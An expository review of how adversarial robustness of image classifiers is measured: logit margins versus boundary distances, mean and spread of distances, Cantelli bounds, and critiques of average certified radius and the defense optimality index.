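An input is fragile at ε if its boundary distance is at most ε, and robust otherwise. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin separates the fragile inputs from the robust ones without error.

The proof considers a finite set of inputs. Suppose the network is margin-consistent, and let λ be the logit margin of the fragile input farthest from the decision boundary. Any other input is fragile exactly when it is no farther from the boundary than this one. By consistency, that is true exactly when its logit margin is at most λ.

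For the converse, suppose two inputs have distances of 0.02 and 0.04 but margins of 3 and 1. At ε = 0.03, only the first is fragile. A margin threshold that flags the first input must be at least 3, so it also flags the second.

The converse can fail when distances tie. Two inputs at the same distance with different margins violate the definition, but they are fragile at exactly the same values of ε, so a perfect threshold can still exist for every ε. Perfect thresholds require only that when two inputs differ in distance, the nearer one has the smaller margin. Exact ties are rare among measured distances, so this exception rarely matters in practice.

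The theorem guarantees a threshold but doesn't give its value. Finding λ for a particular network and ε still takes some measured distances.

### How well trained networks rank their inputs

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, most of them from RobustBench and all trained for robustness in the ℓ∞ norm. They ranked the 10,000 test images by FAB distance and by logit margin, then compared the two rankings. Rescaling the logits doesn't change FAB's output, so saturated gradients are unlikely to explain any agreement.

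They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none beyond chance. At τ = 0.75, the rankings agree on seven pairs out of eight.

They also used the margins to detect images that are fragile at ε = 8/255. The last column below shows how many robust images a threshold flags by mistake if it is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

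| Networks | Kendall's τ | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10 network of Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 83% |

For 30 of the 32 networks, the logit margin is a useful but imperfect guide. Using it to find nearly all the fragile images also flags between an eighth and a third of the robust ones. That is accurate enough for choosing which images to test with a full attack or a formal proof. The results were similar for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, with τ from 0.66 to 0.80, and for five ImageNet networks, with τ from 0.63 to 0.78 on 1,000 images.

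Consistency did not depend on how robust the network was. One CIFAR-100 network had a τ of 0.83 with a robust accuracy of only 18.95%. However, every network in the comparison had some robustness, so these results don't show whether an ordinary network's margins correctly rank its much smaller distances. An ordinary network also has almost no robust images at the usual ε, so a threshold has little to separate.

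#### The two exceptions

Ding et al. and Xu et al. both trained their networks to increase boundary distance directly. Their results show that a network can be robust even if its logit margins don't track its distances to the boundary. Xu et al.'s network had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks.

Two networks are too few to show that the training goal caused the mismatch, and Ngnawé and colleagues compared published networks that differ in several ways rather than matched pairs with and without that goal. An ℓ2 network that appears to come from the method of Ding and colleagues had a τ of 0.66, which is also evidence against a simple rule.

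Unequal weights in the last layer explain little of the mismatch. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance in feature space, τ rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the other. Most of the distortion must therefore occur in the earlier layers.

The features still contain much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict an image's boundary distance from its features, an output they call a pseudo-margin. They used 5,000 training images whose distances they had estimated. On the test images, the pseudo-margin raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for the network of Ding and colleagues, and from 0.43 to 0.62 for that of Xu and colleagues. The share of robust images flagged by mistake fell to 51% and 33%, respectively.

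This improvement also makes it unlikely that noisy distance estimates caused the low correlations, since no predictor could predict pure noise on new images. But fitting the pseudo-margin takes thousands of searches for each network before it can replace any. Because it is fitted to attack results, it will also reproduce any systematic overestimate in them.

#### Longer training

Consistency may weaken if training continues for very long. Ngnawé and colleagues cite work by Papyan and colleagues on neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract towards their average. This can happen when training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly.

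If the contraction were complete, all images of a class would have the same features and therefore the same logit margin, even if their distances to the boundary differed. In practice some variation remains, and Ngnawé and colleagues argue that this variation carries the information about distance. They leave open the question of how collapse affects consistency.

### Comparing networks by their logits

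The evidence on the second use is much less favourable. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with and without adversarial training, using three random seeds for each. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks had 94.5% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under attack, while the adversarially trained networks had 74.0% and 41.5%.

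The ordinary networks nevertheless had larger maximum logits and logit margins on average. Among the adversarially trained networks, the most common margins were close to zero and few exceeded 5. Ranking the two kinds of network by average logit margin would therefore reverse their order of robustness.

Although logit margins ranked the networks wrongly, they were useful for ranking images within an adversarially trained network, because images with larger margins were much more likely to withstand attack.

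Rescaling can give any robust network large margins, so small margins can't be necessary in general for a network to be robust overall. Seguin and colleagues describe them as necessary, but their own data also suggest otherwise. Late in adversarial training, the maximum logits on the training images rose to a high average while the network stayed robust.

An ordinary network's confidence also cannot show which images are fragile for a robust network. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images in each class by confidence. For 11.8% of images, the ranks in an ordinary and an adversarially trained network differed by more than half the length of the list. Between two adversarially trained networks, about 1.1% of images differed by that much.

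Ngnawé and colleagues later showed that logit margins aren't comparable even among robust networks. The table gives the logit threshold that catches 95% of fragile images at ε = 8/255 for five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. MART and TRADES are variants of adversarial training, and the last two networks come from Sehwag and colleagues and Addepalli and colleagues.

| Network | Logit threshold | Robust accuracy |
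|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 11.04 | 36.91% |
| MART | 8.35 | 39.12% |
| TRADES | 4.11 | 42.23% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 2.83 | 55.54% |
| Addepalli and colleagues (2021) | 1.20 | 51.06% |

A logit margin of 3 is well above the last network's threshold but well below the first network's. The thresholds differ by a factor of nine for the same ε, and the networks with the highest thresholds are the least robust of the five.

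Logit margins can still help compare networks if they are first calibrated against distances. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distances from 500 random test images to the decision boundary and chose the logit threshold that best reproduced robust accuracy on that sample. They then estimated robust accuracy on the full test set as the share of images the network classified correctly with a margin above the threshold.

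For most networks, a sample of 300 images was enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. The estimates were inaccurate for the two networks with low τ. The method therefore replaces most but not all of the distance searches, and the sample can also be used to check whether the network is consistent enough.

### Disturbances to the weights and outputs

The logit margin matters more directly when the disturbance changes the network instead of the image. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that choose among a fixed list of answers. By their stability lemma, a correct answer that leads by more than γ stays on top if no score moves by as much as γ/2. Kiselev uses the same condition for rounded weights.

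Li and colleagues extend the reasoning to small random changes in a model's parameters. If such a change moves each score by at most γ/2, every input that the original model gets wrong has a margin of at most γ in the changed model. The count of inputs with margins of at most γ therefore includes all the original model's errors, along with some correct but fragile predictions.

Raw margins vary between models and tasks, so Li and colleagues set γ to the 25th percentile of the margins on held-out perturbed examples instead of using one fixed value. This way, γ scales with the logits.

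#### Why the slope drops out

Kiselev's formulas explain why distance matters less here. If rounding the weights changes the logit gap between two classes from $g$ to $g_Q$, their boundary moves by about $|g_Q - g| / \|\nabla g\|$. Whether it reaches the input depends on the ratio of this movement to the first-order distance:

$$\frac{|g_Q - g| / \|\nabla g\|}{|g| / \|\nabla g\|} = \frac{|g_Q - g|}{|g|}$$

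The slope cancels, so the ratio depends only on the logits. An input can be very close to the boundary and still be safe if the boundary moves by less than the distance between them.

#### Does a larger scale help?

The ratio also shows that a large margin does not protect a classifier if the disturbance grows with the margin. For example, model A has $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, and we round its two weights to 4 bits. We assume that the 16 levels are evenly spaced from −4 to 4, a range set by the largest weight, and that the constant −5 keeps full precision. The weight 3 becomes 2.93, and the weight 4 does not change.

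Multiplying the model by 10 also stretches the range to run from −40 to 40, so the levels are ten times as far apart. The table shows the gap at (1, 1) after rounding, and again after an additional error flips the most significant bit of the first weight:

| Model | Original gap | After rounding | After the bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.93 | −2.33 |
| A, logits × 10 | 20 | 19.3 | −23.3 |

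Both models withstand the rounding and fail after the bit flip. Whenever the range of levels scales with the size of the weights, as in Kiselev's experiments, rescaling increases the disturbance and the margin by the same factor. Larger logits help only against a disturbance of fixed size, such as fixed-strength noise added to the final logits.

In networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, the logit margin has a natural unit. Flipping one weight in the last layer changes a logit by exactly 2, so a class that leads by 20 still leads after any nine such flips. Rescaling the weights cannot inflate this margin, because each weight must be +1 or −1.

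In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) train networks to tolerate random bit flips in low-power memory. Their loss subtracts a constant $m$ from the true class's logit before computing cross-entropy, so that logit must exceed the others by more to reach the same loss. They also squash the logits smoothly into the range from −100 to 100. Without a limit, a network could reach any required margin by scaling up its logits.

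Yayla and Kumar also say that the network could reduce this loss by lowering all its logits together, but shifting them all by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The limit only partly prevents the network from reducing the loss by scaling up its logits, because they can still grow until they approach 100.

Their results are still encouraging. With 4-bit weights and 1% of the bits flipped, accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, was 15.32% higher than with ordinary cross-entropy. If the range of quantization levels scales with the weights, logit scale alone can't explain this gain, so the margins must have grown relative to the effect of the bit flips. Raising $m$ above its best value didn't make the network more tolerant of bit flips, and it often lowered accuracy when no bits were flipped.

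### What perturbation tests add

Altering an image slightly to see whether its label changes may be pointless if the logit margin already indicates fragility. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested six mild changes: a 2° rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that keep the label with the stability of the confidence.

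They judged the score by how well it detects wrong predictions, which is a different goal from estimating boundary distance. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Across 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, the consistency score reached 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence and 0.874 for the logit margin. It also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

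Their explanation begins with another version of the stability lemma, in which a change to the image can flip the label only if the original logit margin is at most √2 times the ℓ2 length of the resulting change in the logits. A flip therefore depends on both the margin and how far the logits move. Among images with similar margins, how far the logits moved barely separated correct from wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 0.515. In the convolutional networks, it was also nearly uncorrelated with the margin, so the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins.

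These were ordinary networks, so logit margins can indicate stability under mild everyday changes even without adversarial training. That stability is different from boundary distance. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images about half as far in the ℓ2 norm as brightening did, but it flipped 21.7% of the predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening.

#### A guarantee from logits alone

Kalita and Singh also turned their inequality into a guarantee that needs neither labels nor a Lipschitz constant. They apply the six changes to each calibration image and record √2 times the largest movement of its logits. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold and certify any new image whose logit margin exceeds it. If the new images come from the same distribution, the probability that an image is certified and then flips under any of the six changes is at most 5%.

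The guarantee held in all 84 runs, and the highest observed rate was 0.3%. The method certified 23.2% of images on average, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the threshold too, so rescaling can't produce false certificates. The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial perturbations, because calibration measures only how the logits respond to the six chosen changes.

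#### When the logits are misleading

The consistency score detected errors better than the logit margin when image corruption had inflated the network's confidence. On images with added noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher. But a detector that combined consistency with confidence gained almost nothing on noisy images unless its training data included labelled examples of similar noise.

When images were attacked using projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the score separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. The softmax AUROC was below 0.5 because the attacked images tended to receive more confident predictions than the clean ones. Kalita and Singh then designed an attack meant to change the label and also keep the new label stable under the six changes. At a limit of 4/255, its strongest version reduced the score's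 AUROC to 0.09, but it succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 98% for the plain attack.

Robust networks might handle attacked images better. An image whose label changed after a move of at most ε is within ε of the boundary. If a network were margin-consistent on attacked images as well as clean ones, every successful attack would therefore have a logit margin below the network's threshold for ε.

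Ngnawé and colleagues found very small logit margins on adversarial images from FAB, but FAB searches for points just across the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero in any network. An attack that continues well past the boundary would be a harder test. The researchers measured consistency only on unaltered test images and left specially crafted images to future research.

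## Mean, spread and the lower tail of the distances

Running an attack on a test set gives one boundary distance per image, and researchers often summarize these distances by their average. Computing the average does not require choosing ε. Any increase in an image's distance also raises the average, whereas robust accuracy at a fixed ε changes only when an image's distance crosses ε.

### The mean as an area

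Let $D_i$ be the boundary distance of image $i$, with $D_i = 0$ if the network misclassifies it, so that robust accuracy $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the share of the $n$ images with $D_i > \varepsilon$. A single image counts as a success from ε = 0 up to $D_i$ and as a failure after that, so it adds a strip of length $D_i$ and height $1/n$ to the area under the robustness curve. Adding the strips gives

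$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n D_i$$

The mean distance is therefore the area under the curve. It avoids choosing a single ε by weighting all values equally, including perturbations so large that people would no longer recognise the picture.

The identity also allows a quick consistency check. The curve never rises, so a rectangle of width ε and height $\rho(\varepsilon)$ always fits under it, and the mean is at least $\varepsilon\,\rho(\varepsilon)$. A network with 80% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 must therefore have a mean distance of at least 0.40. Robust accuracy at a small ε cannot be inferred from the mean, because a mean of 0.40 is compatible with almost any value.

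### A longer average with fewer survivors

Suppose two networks each classify five images correctly, at these distances from the boundary (sets A and B have nothing to do with models A and B above):

| Set | Distances | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 100% |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 20% |

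Set B has the larger mean, but an attacker with a limit of 0.25 can change four of its five predictions and none of A's. One image accounts for 80% of B's mean, and the other four have an average distance of 0.15.

The standard deviation of B's distances is larger than their mean. Distances can't be negative, so a spread that large usually means that many of them are short and a few are very long.

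A standard deviation treats deviations above and below the mean alike. For example, set C has five images at distances 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 from the decision boundary, and set D has five at 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Both sets have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can distinguish them. Yet a perturbation of size ε = 0.25 can change the classification of one image in C and none in D, while at ε = 0.5 it can change one in C and four in D.

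### What the mean and spread guarantee

They do limit how many inputs can lie close to the boundary. If the distances have mean μ and standard deviation $s$, Cantelli's inequality gives, for any ε below μ,

$$\text{share of inputs with } D \le \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (\mu - \varepsilon)^2}$$

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof, which works as follows for distances. For any $t \ge 0$, the average of $(\mu - D + t)^2$ over all inputs is $s^2 + t^2$. For every input with $D \le \varepsilon$, this square is at least $(\mu - \varepsilon + t)^2$. The share of such inputs is therefore at most $(s^2 + t^2)/(\mu - \varepsilon + t)^2$, and choosing $t = s^2/(\mu - \varepsilon)$ gives the bound.

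For set A at ε = 0.25, the bound is 6%. One failure among the five images would be 20%, so the bound proves that every image in A survives. For set B, the bound is 87% and the true share is 80%. For sets C and D, the bound is 39%, while the true share is 20% for C and zero for D.

The inequality can't be improved without further information, because some distributions reach it exactly. For example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 39% of the inputs could lie at 0.25 and the other 61% at 0.66. Because the bound has to allow for such distributions, the mean must exceed ε by about 4.4 standard deviations to guarantee that at most 5% of inputs lie within ε of the boundary. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 1.6 would be enough.

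Anyone who has the individual distances can count those below ε, so Cantelli's bound is mainly useful for papers that give only a mean and a spread. It applies only to the distances used to calculate those two figures. If an attack overestimated those distances, more inputs may lie near the true boundary than the bound allows. Certified radii are safer because any input within ε of the boundary has a certified radius of at most ε.

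### Three meanings of "plus or minus"

In a reported distance of 0.50 ± 0.20, the 0.20 can mean at least three things. It may be the standard deviation across inputs, which describes how much the network's robustness varies from one input to another. Testing more inputs makes this figure more accurate but doesn't shrink it.

The ± may instead be the standard error of the mean, which measures how much the average would vary across different samples of images. It is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. With set B's standard deviation of 0.90, it would be 0.040 for 500 images and 0.009 for 10,000, so a small standard error can accompany a large spread. For a comparison of two networks on the same images, the relevant standard error is that of the mean per-image difference, which is often smaller.

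A researcher may train several networks in the same way from different random starting weights and report how much their mean distances vary. A claim that one training method beats another has to be judged against this variation, and measuring one network on more images can't reduce it.

Scionis and colleagues report an attack's optimality index as 98.94 ± 0.23, where 0.23 is the variation across 13 models. A reader who mistook this for variation across images would greatly underestimate how much the images differ.

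### Dividing the mean by the spread

Rescaling the logits multiplies the mean and standard deviation of the logit margins across inputs by the same factor, so the mean divided by the standard deviation doesn't depend on logit scale. This ratio looks like a way to compare networks with little computation and without measuring distances.

But the ratio has no unit of length, so it measures only how uniform the distances are. In the most favourable case, a linear two-class network that classifies everything correctly, each logit margin is the distance times a constant, so the ratio is the same for the logit margins as for the distances. It is 7.9 for set A, but it would still be 7.9 if every distance in A were ten times shorter, which would reduce robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 from 100% to 0%.

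Li and colleagues define a different quantity with a similar name, the margin-to-spread ratio. It concerns the logits of a single prediction:

$$\text{margin-to-spread ratio} = \frac{\text{correct logit} - \text{mean of the wrong logits}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong logits}}$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the wrong logits have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct logit is 1.5 above that mean, so the ratio of this gap to the standard deviation is 3. Shifting or rescaling all the logits together doesn't change the ratio.

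The ratio was developed to compare language models trained with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for updating a network's weights. It was larger for AdamW when the models had seen a lot of training data, and larger for Muon when they had seen little. Across 72 models, the ratio was a good indicator of how much random noise could be added to the weights before the model's loss rose by a set amount, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

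For noise added directly to the logits, they use Cantelli's inequality to prove a guarantee. If the ratio is $r$, the wrong logits have standard deviation κ and the noise on each logit has standard deviation σ, the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the correct one is at least

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + 1 + 2\sigma^2/\kappa^2}$$

However, a prediction changes as soon as *one* wrong answer overtakes the correct one, and averaging over all the wrong answers can obscure a close rival. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives the correct class a logit of 10, one rival 9.9 and the other 98 classes zero. The margin-to-spread ratio is 10, more than three times as high as in the first example, even though the top two logits are nearly tied. Li and colleagues note that their guarantee limits the chance of an error only when $r^2$ is much larger than the number of candidate answers. In this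 example, it would allow a 98% chance of error even without noise.

Like the other ratios of logits, the margin-to-spread ratio can't be converted into a boundary distance.

### Minimum margin against average margin

The shortest distance in a dataset and the average distance can move in opposite directions during training. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu showed this with logistic regression trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The two digits are linearly separable, meaning that some straight boundary classifies every training image correctly. Because logistic regression is a linear classifier, the linear formula gives the distances exactly.

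The minimum distance rose during training towards the largest value that any linear classifier can achieve, as the result of Soudry and colleagues predicts. The average distance dropped sharply in the first few passes through the data and then kept falling. Histograms showed that most images moved closer to the boundary. Wu and Yu reported the same pattern for nonlinear networks.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one class has nine points at (2, 0) and one at (0.2, 1), and the other class consists of the same ten points reflected through the origin. Here are two boundaries that classify all of them correctly:

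| Boundary | Distance of the nine points | Distance of the tenth | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.82 |
| $x_1 + 1.8x_2 = 0$ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Tilting the boundary away from the tenth point brings it closer to the other nine. Training that maximises the minimum distance produces this tilted boundary, whose mean distance from the points is barely half that of the original.

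Whether the average distance indicates robustness better than the minimum, as Wu and Yu concluded, depends on ε. In the example, the second boundary protects every point at ε = 0.5, while the first protects 90%. At ε = 1.5, the first still protects 90% and the second protects none. The minimum is still a poor summary because it depends on a single input and tends to fall as the test set grows.

They also designed a training penalty that encourages a larger average margin in feature space while limiting the network's Lipschitz constant. The penalty stops counting margins above a set ceiling because, they explain, a few outliers could otherwise dominate the average. An average of measured distances has no such ceiling by default.

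### Two measurements that cannot both be right

Mean distance and robust accuracy seem to contradict each other in Wu and Yu's results for convolutional networks on MNIST. Wu and Yu compared ordinary training with Lipschitz regularization, which discourages steep layers, and with their own penalty. They measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent in the ℓ2 norm. The last column of the table gives the smallest mean distance that the attack results allow, found by applying the rectangle argument to each of their four values of ε.

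| Training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | Reported mean distance | Smallest mean implied by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.95% | 90.48% | 88.72% | 87.52% | 1.01 | 1.81 |
| Lipschitz regularization | 97.21% | 87.83% | 58.30% | 26.96% | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Average-margin penalty | 97.90% | 97.60% | 97.51% | 97.33% | 1.40 | 1.95 |

The ordinary network's reported mean distance of 1.01 conflicts with its reported robust accuracy of 87.52% at ε = 2. If 87.52% of images lay more than 2 from the boundary, those images alone would bring the mean to at least 1.75. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the mean is a poor measure of robustness, even though they give the ordinary network a shorter mean distance than the Lipschitz-regularized one and more than three times its robust accuracy.

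Minor differences in method don't explain the gap. Wu and Yu assign negative distances to misclassified images, but these are fewer than 1% of the images. They estimated distances on only 500 images, but their method caps each distance at 5, so the standard error is at most about 0.1.

Both measurements have larger sources of error. The distance estimate divides the logit gap by the steepest gradient found at random points within a distance of 5 from the image. That radius is several times larger than the distances being estimated, so the neighbourhood probably includes slopes much steeper than those between the image and the boundary, which makes the estimate too short. Missing a steep region would make the estimate too long, as it does for CLEVER.

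The attack probably failed on many images. The ordinary network's accuracy fell by only three points between ε = 1 and ε = 2, whereas the accuracy of an ordinary network with one hidden layer fell from 49.23% to 5.06% over the same range. Such a plateau is typical of gradient masking. Wu and Yu found that running the attack for more than 1,000 steps changed little, but more steps don't help once the gradient has vanished.

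These errors widen the gap between the two results, because one shortens the distances and the other inflates robust accuracy. The true mean for the ordinary network is probably above 1.01, but the results don't show by how much, so they don't establish that the mean ranks these networks wrongly. It is also unclear how much the average-margin penalty helped, since its row has the same plateau and a similar mismatch. For the networks with one hidden layer, the reported means are compatible with the attack results under all three kinds of training.

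### The case against the average certified radius

Randomized smoothing certifies a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies of an input that get the most common label. Researchers often rank smoothed classifiers by average certified radius, the mean of these radii, counting misclassified inputs as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should abandon this metric.

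If a classifier always predicts the same class, adding noise to an input never changes its prediction, so only the number of noisy copies limits the radius it can certify. With enough copies, its average certified radius exceeds any chosen number, even though it misclassifies every input from the other classes.

They compare it with a classifier that has $p_A = 0.9$ and the right label on every input. The dataset has two equally common classes, the noise has σ = 1, and the accepted risk of a false certificate is one in a thousand:

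| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with $p_A = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, even though neither classifier changes. The differences are small at these sample sizes, but above 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead. With the usual 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the other classifier's average cannot exceed 1.28.

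Sun and colleagues also object that the average favours easy inputs. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input increases its certified radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising $p_A$ from 0 to 0.76 on another. An input with $p_A$ below one half contributes nothing, so a small improvement on a difficult input doesn't change the average unless it lifts $p_A$ above one half.

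To test whether this matters in practice, they designed a training method that concentrates on easy images. It discards difficult images partway through training, repeats the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. On CIFAR-10, it achieved the highest average certified radius of the methods they compared. The table shows results for σ = 0.5, where certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. Gaussian training only adds noise to the training images, and CAT-RS has the highest average radius of the earlier methods.

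| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Concentrating on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The new method raised the average by 35% compared with Gaussian training but lowered accuracy at radius 0 by more than nine percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about small perturbations would prefer the network with the lowest average in the table.

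Discarding difficult images is sometimes worthwhile, however. When Sun and colleagues did this without the other two changes, accuracy at radius 0 was 68.4%, almost the same as with Gaussian training, and certified accuracy was higher at every larger radius they list. At σ = 1, the same change lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 4.7 points.

The practice they criticise was common. They found that seven of 13 papers on general methods for smoothing, from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, claimed the best results based on the average certified radius without improving at every radius.

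### Which objections apply to measured distances?

The constant classifier is just as much of a problem for boundary distance. No perturbation changes its prediction, so the distance is infinite for every image it classifies correctly, and the mean distance is infinite too.

Limiting pixels to their valid range doesn't fully solve this. A classifier for ten equally common classes could label every picture "cat" except a completely white one. It would be wrong on nine images out of ten. But if every test image contains a black pixel, each correctly classified image is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from the white picture. With errors counted as zero, the mean distance is then 0.1, more than three times the customary limit of 8/255.

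With the signed average that Wu and Yu use, each of the nine misclassified images counts as −1, and the mean falls to −0.8. The signed average reveals a constant classifier unless one class makes up more than half of the data, but reporting clean accuracy with the mean reveals it in every case.

The dependence on noisy copies mostly doesn't apply to distances estimated by attacks. A larger attack budget can also change these distances, and it may reverse the ranking of two networks. But the distances can only shrink as the budget grows, and they can't fall below the true distance. The average certified radius of the constant classifier, in contrast, keeps growing because there is no finite distance for it to approach.

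The objection about easy inputs applies only partly to measured distances. The extreme sensitivity near $p_A = 1$ comes from $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns small changes in probability into large changes in radius. Measured distances don't involve this conversion, so an extra 0.1 adds the same amount to the total for any image. The mean still has the weakness seen in set B, because moving an image from 2.3 to 2.4 raises it as much as moving one from 0.1 to 0.2, although only the second change helps against an attacker limited to 0.15.

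Training for a high mean could therefore still encourage a network to neglect difficult images. It would do so less strongly than training for a high average certified radius, at least if gaining 0.1 takes similar effort for easy and difficult images, which nobody has established.

### Robustness curves that cross

Sun and colleagues recommend looking at the whole distribution. They call one smoothed classifier consistently better than another only if it has more inputs above every value of $p_A$ from one half upwards. The equivalent for boundary distance is that one network's robustness curve lies above the other's at every ε. That network then also has the larger mean distance, and none of its percentiles is lower. When the curves cross, which network ranks as more robust can depend on the summary statistic used.

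Scionis and colleagues found that crossings are common among published defences. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the networks shifted in rank by at least five places as ε varied. In the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet, all ten networks shifted by at least two places.

Some of this movement reflects near-ties. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 67.3%. The tests used 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A network in the middle of this group could move several places without a substantial change in robustness.

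Other reversals are much larger. The comparison includes a network that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, and one that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations only. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of 58.9% and the second 70.3%. The curves cross at a larger limit, and the first network has the larger total area under its curve.

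To rank networks without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the defense optimality index. They first build an imaginary best defence by taking, for each image, the longest distance that any network in the pool achieves. The index for a network is the area under its own robustness curve divided by the area under the curve of this imaginary defence:

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{area for the network}}{\text{area for the best defence on each image}}$$

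The index equals the network's mean distance divided by the mean of the best distances, by the area identity. All networks tested on the same images share the denominator, so the index ranks them in the same order as mean distance does. Adding a strong network to the pool can lower the other networks' scores but can't change their order.

The index therefore has the same weakness as the mean. If sets A and B describe the same five images in the same order, the best distances are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.4, with a mean of 0.86. Set A scores 58% and set B scores 70%, although four of B's images can be misclassified with smaller perturbations than any of A's. For the two real networks, the index is 60.4% for the network by Maini and colleagues and 59.5% for the network by Wang and colleagues. The index thus ranks the Maini network higher by less than one point, although its robust accuracy at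 ε = 0.5 is more than 11 points lower.

Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a defence is stronger against small or large perturbations, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

An index that does not use an ε still depends on the choice of norm. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest index in the ℓ∞ norm, 87.7%, ranks 16th of 20 in the ℓ2 norm.

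### Classes and groups near the boundary

The same average can also occur when distances differ greatly between kinds of input. Suppose 90% of the images belong to one group, with a mean distance of 0.6, and 10% to another, with a mean distance of 0.1. The overall mean is 0.55, close to the first group's mean and more than five times the second's.

The standard deviation doesn't reveal the problem either. The gap between the two groups alone produces a standard deviation of 0.15, but it could also be 0.15 if fragile images were scattered evenly across both groups. Telling these two cases apart requires separate statistics for each group.

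*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of three classes that a classifier labels with similar accuracy. One class lies much closer to the decision boundary than the other two. For each class, the paper plots the share of samples farther than a distance τ from the boundary. The curve for the vulnerable class falls much faster as τ increases, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

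Dooley calls such a difference between classes or groups robustness bias. He warns that, across many models, an attacker may find it easier to change predictions for face images of Black people than for those of people of other races. Two people could then have the same chance of a correct result on an unaltered photograph but very different protection against tampering.

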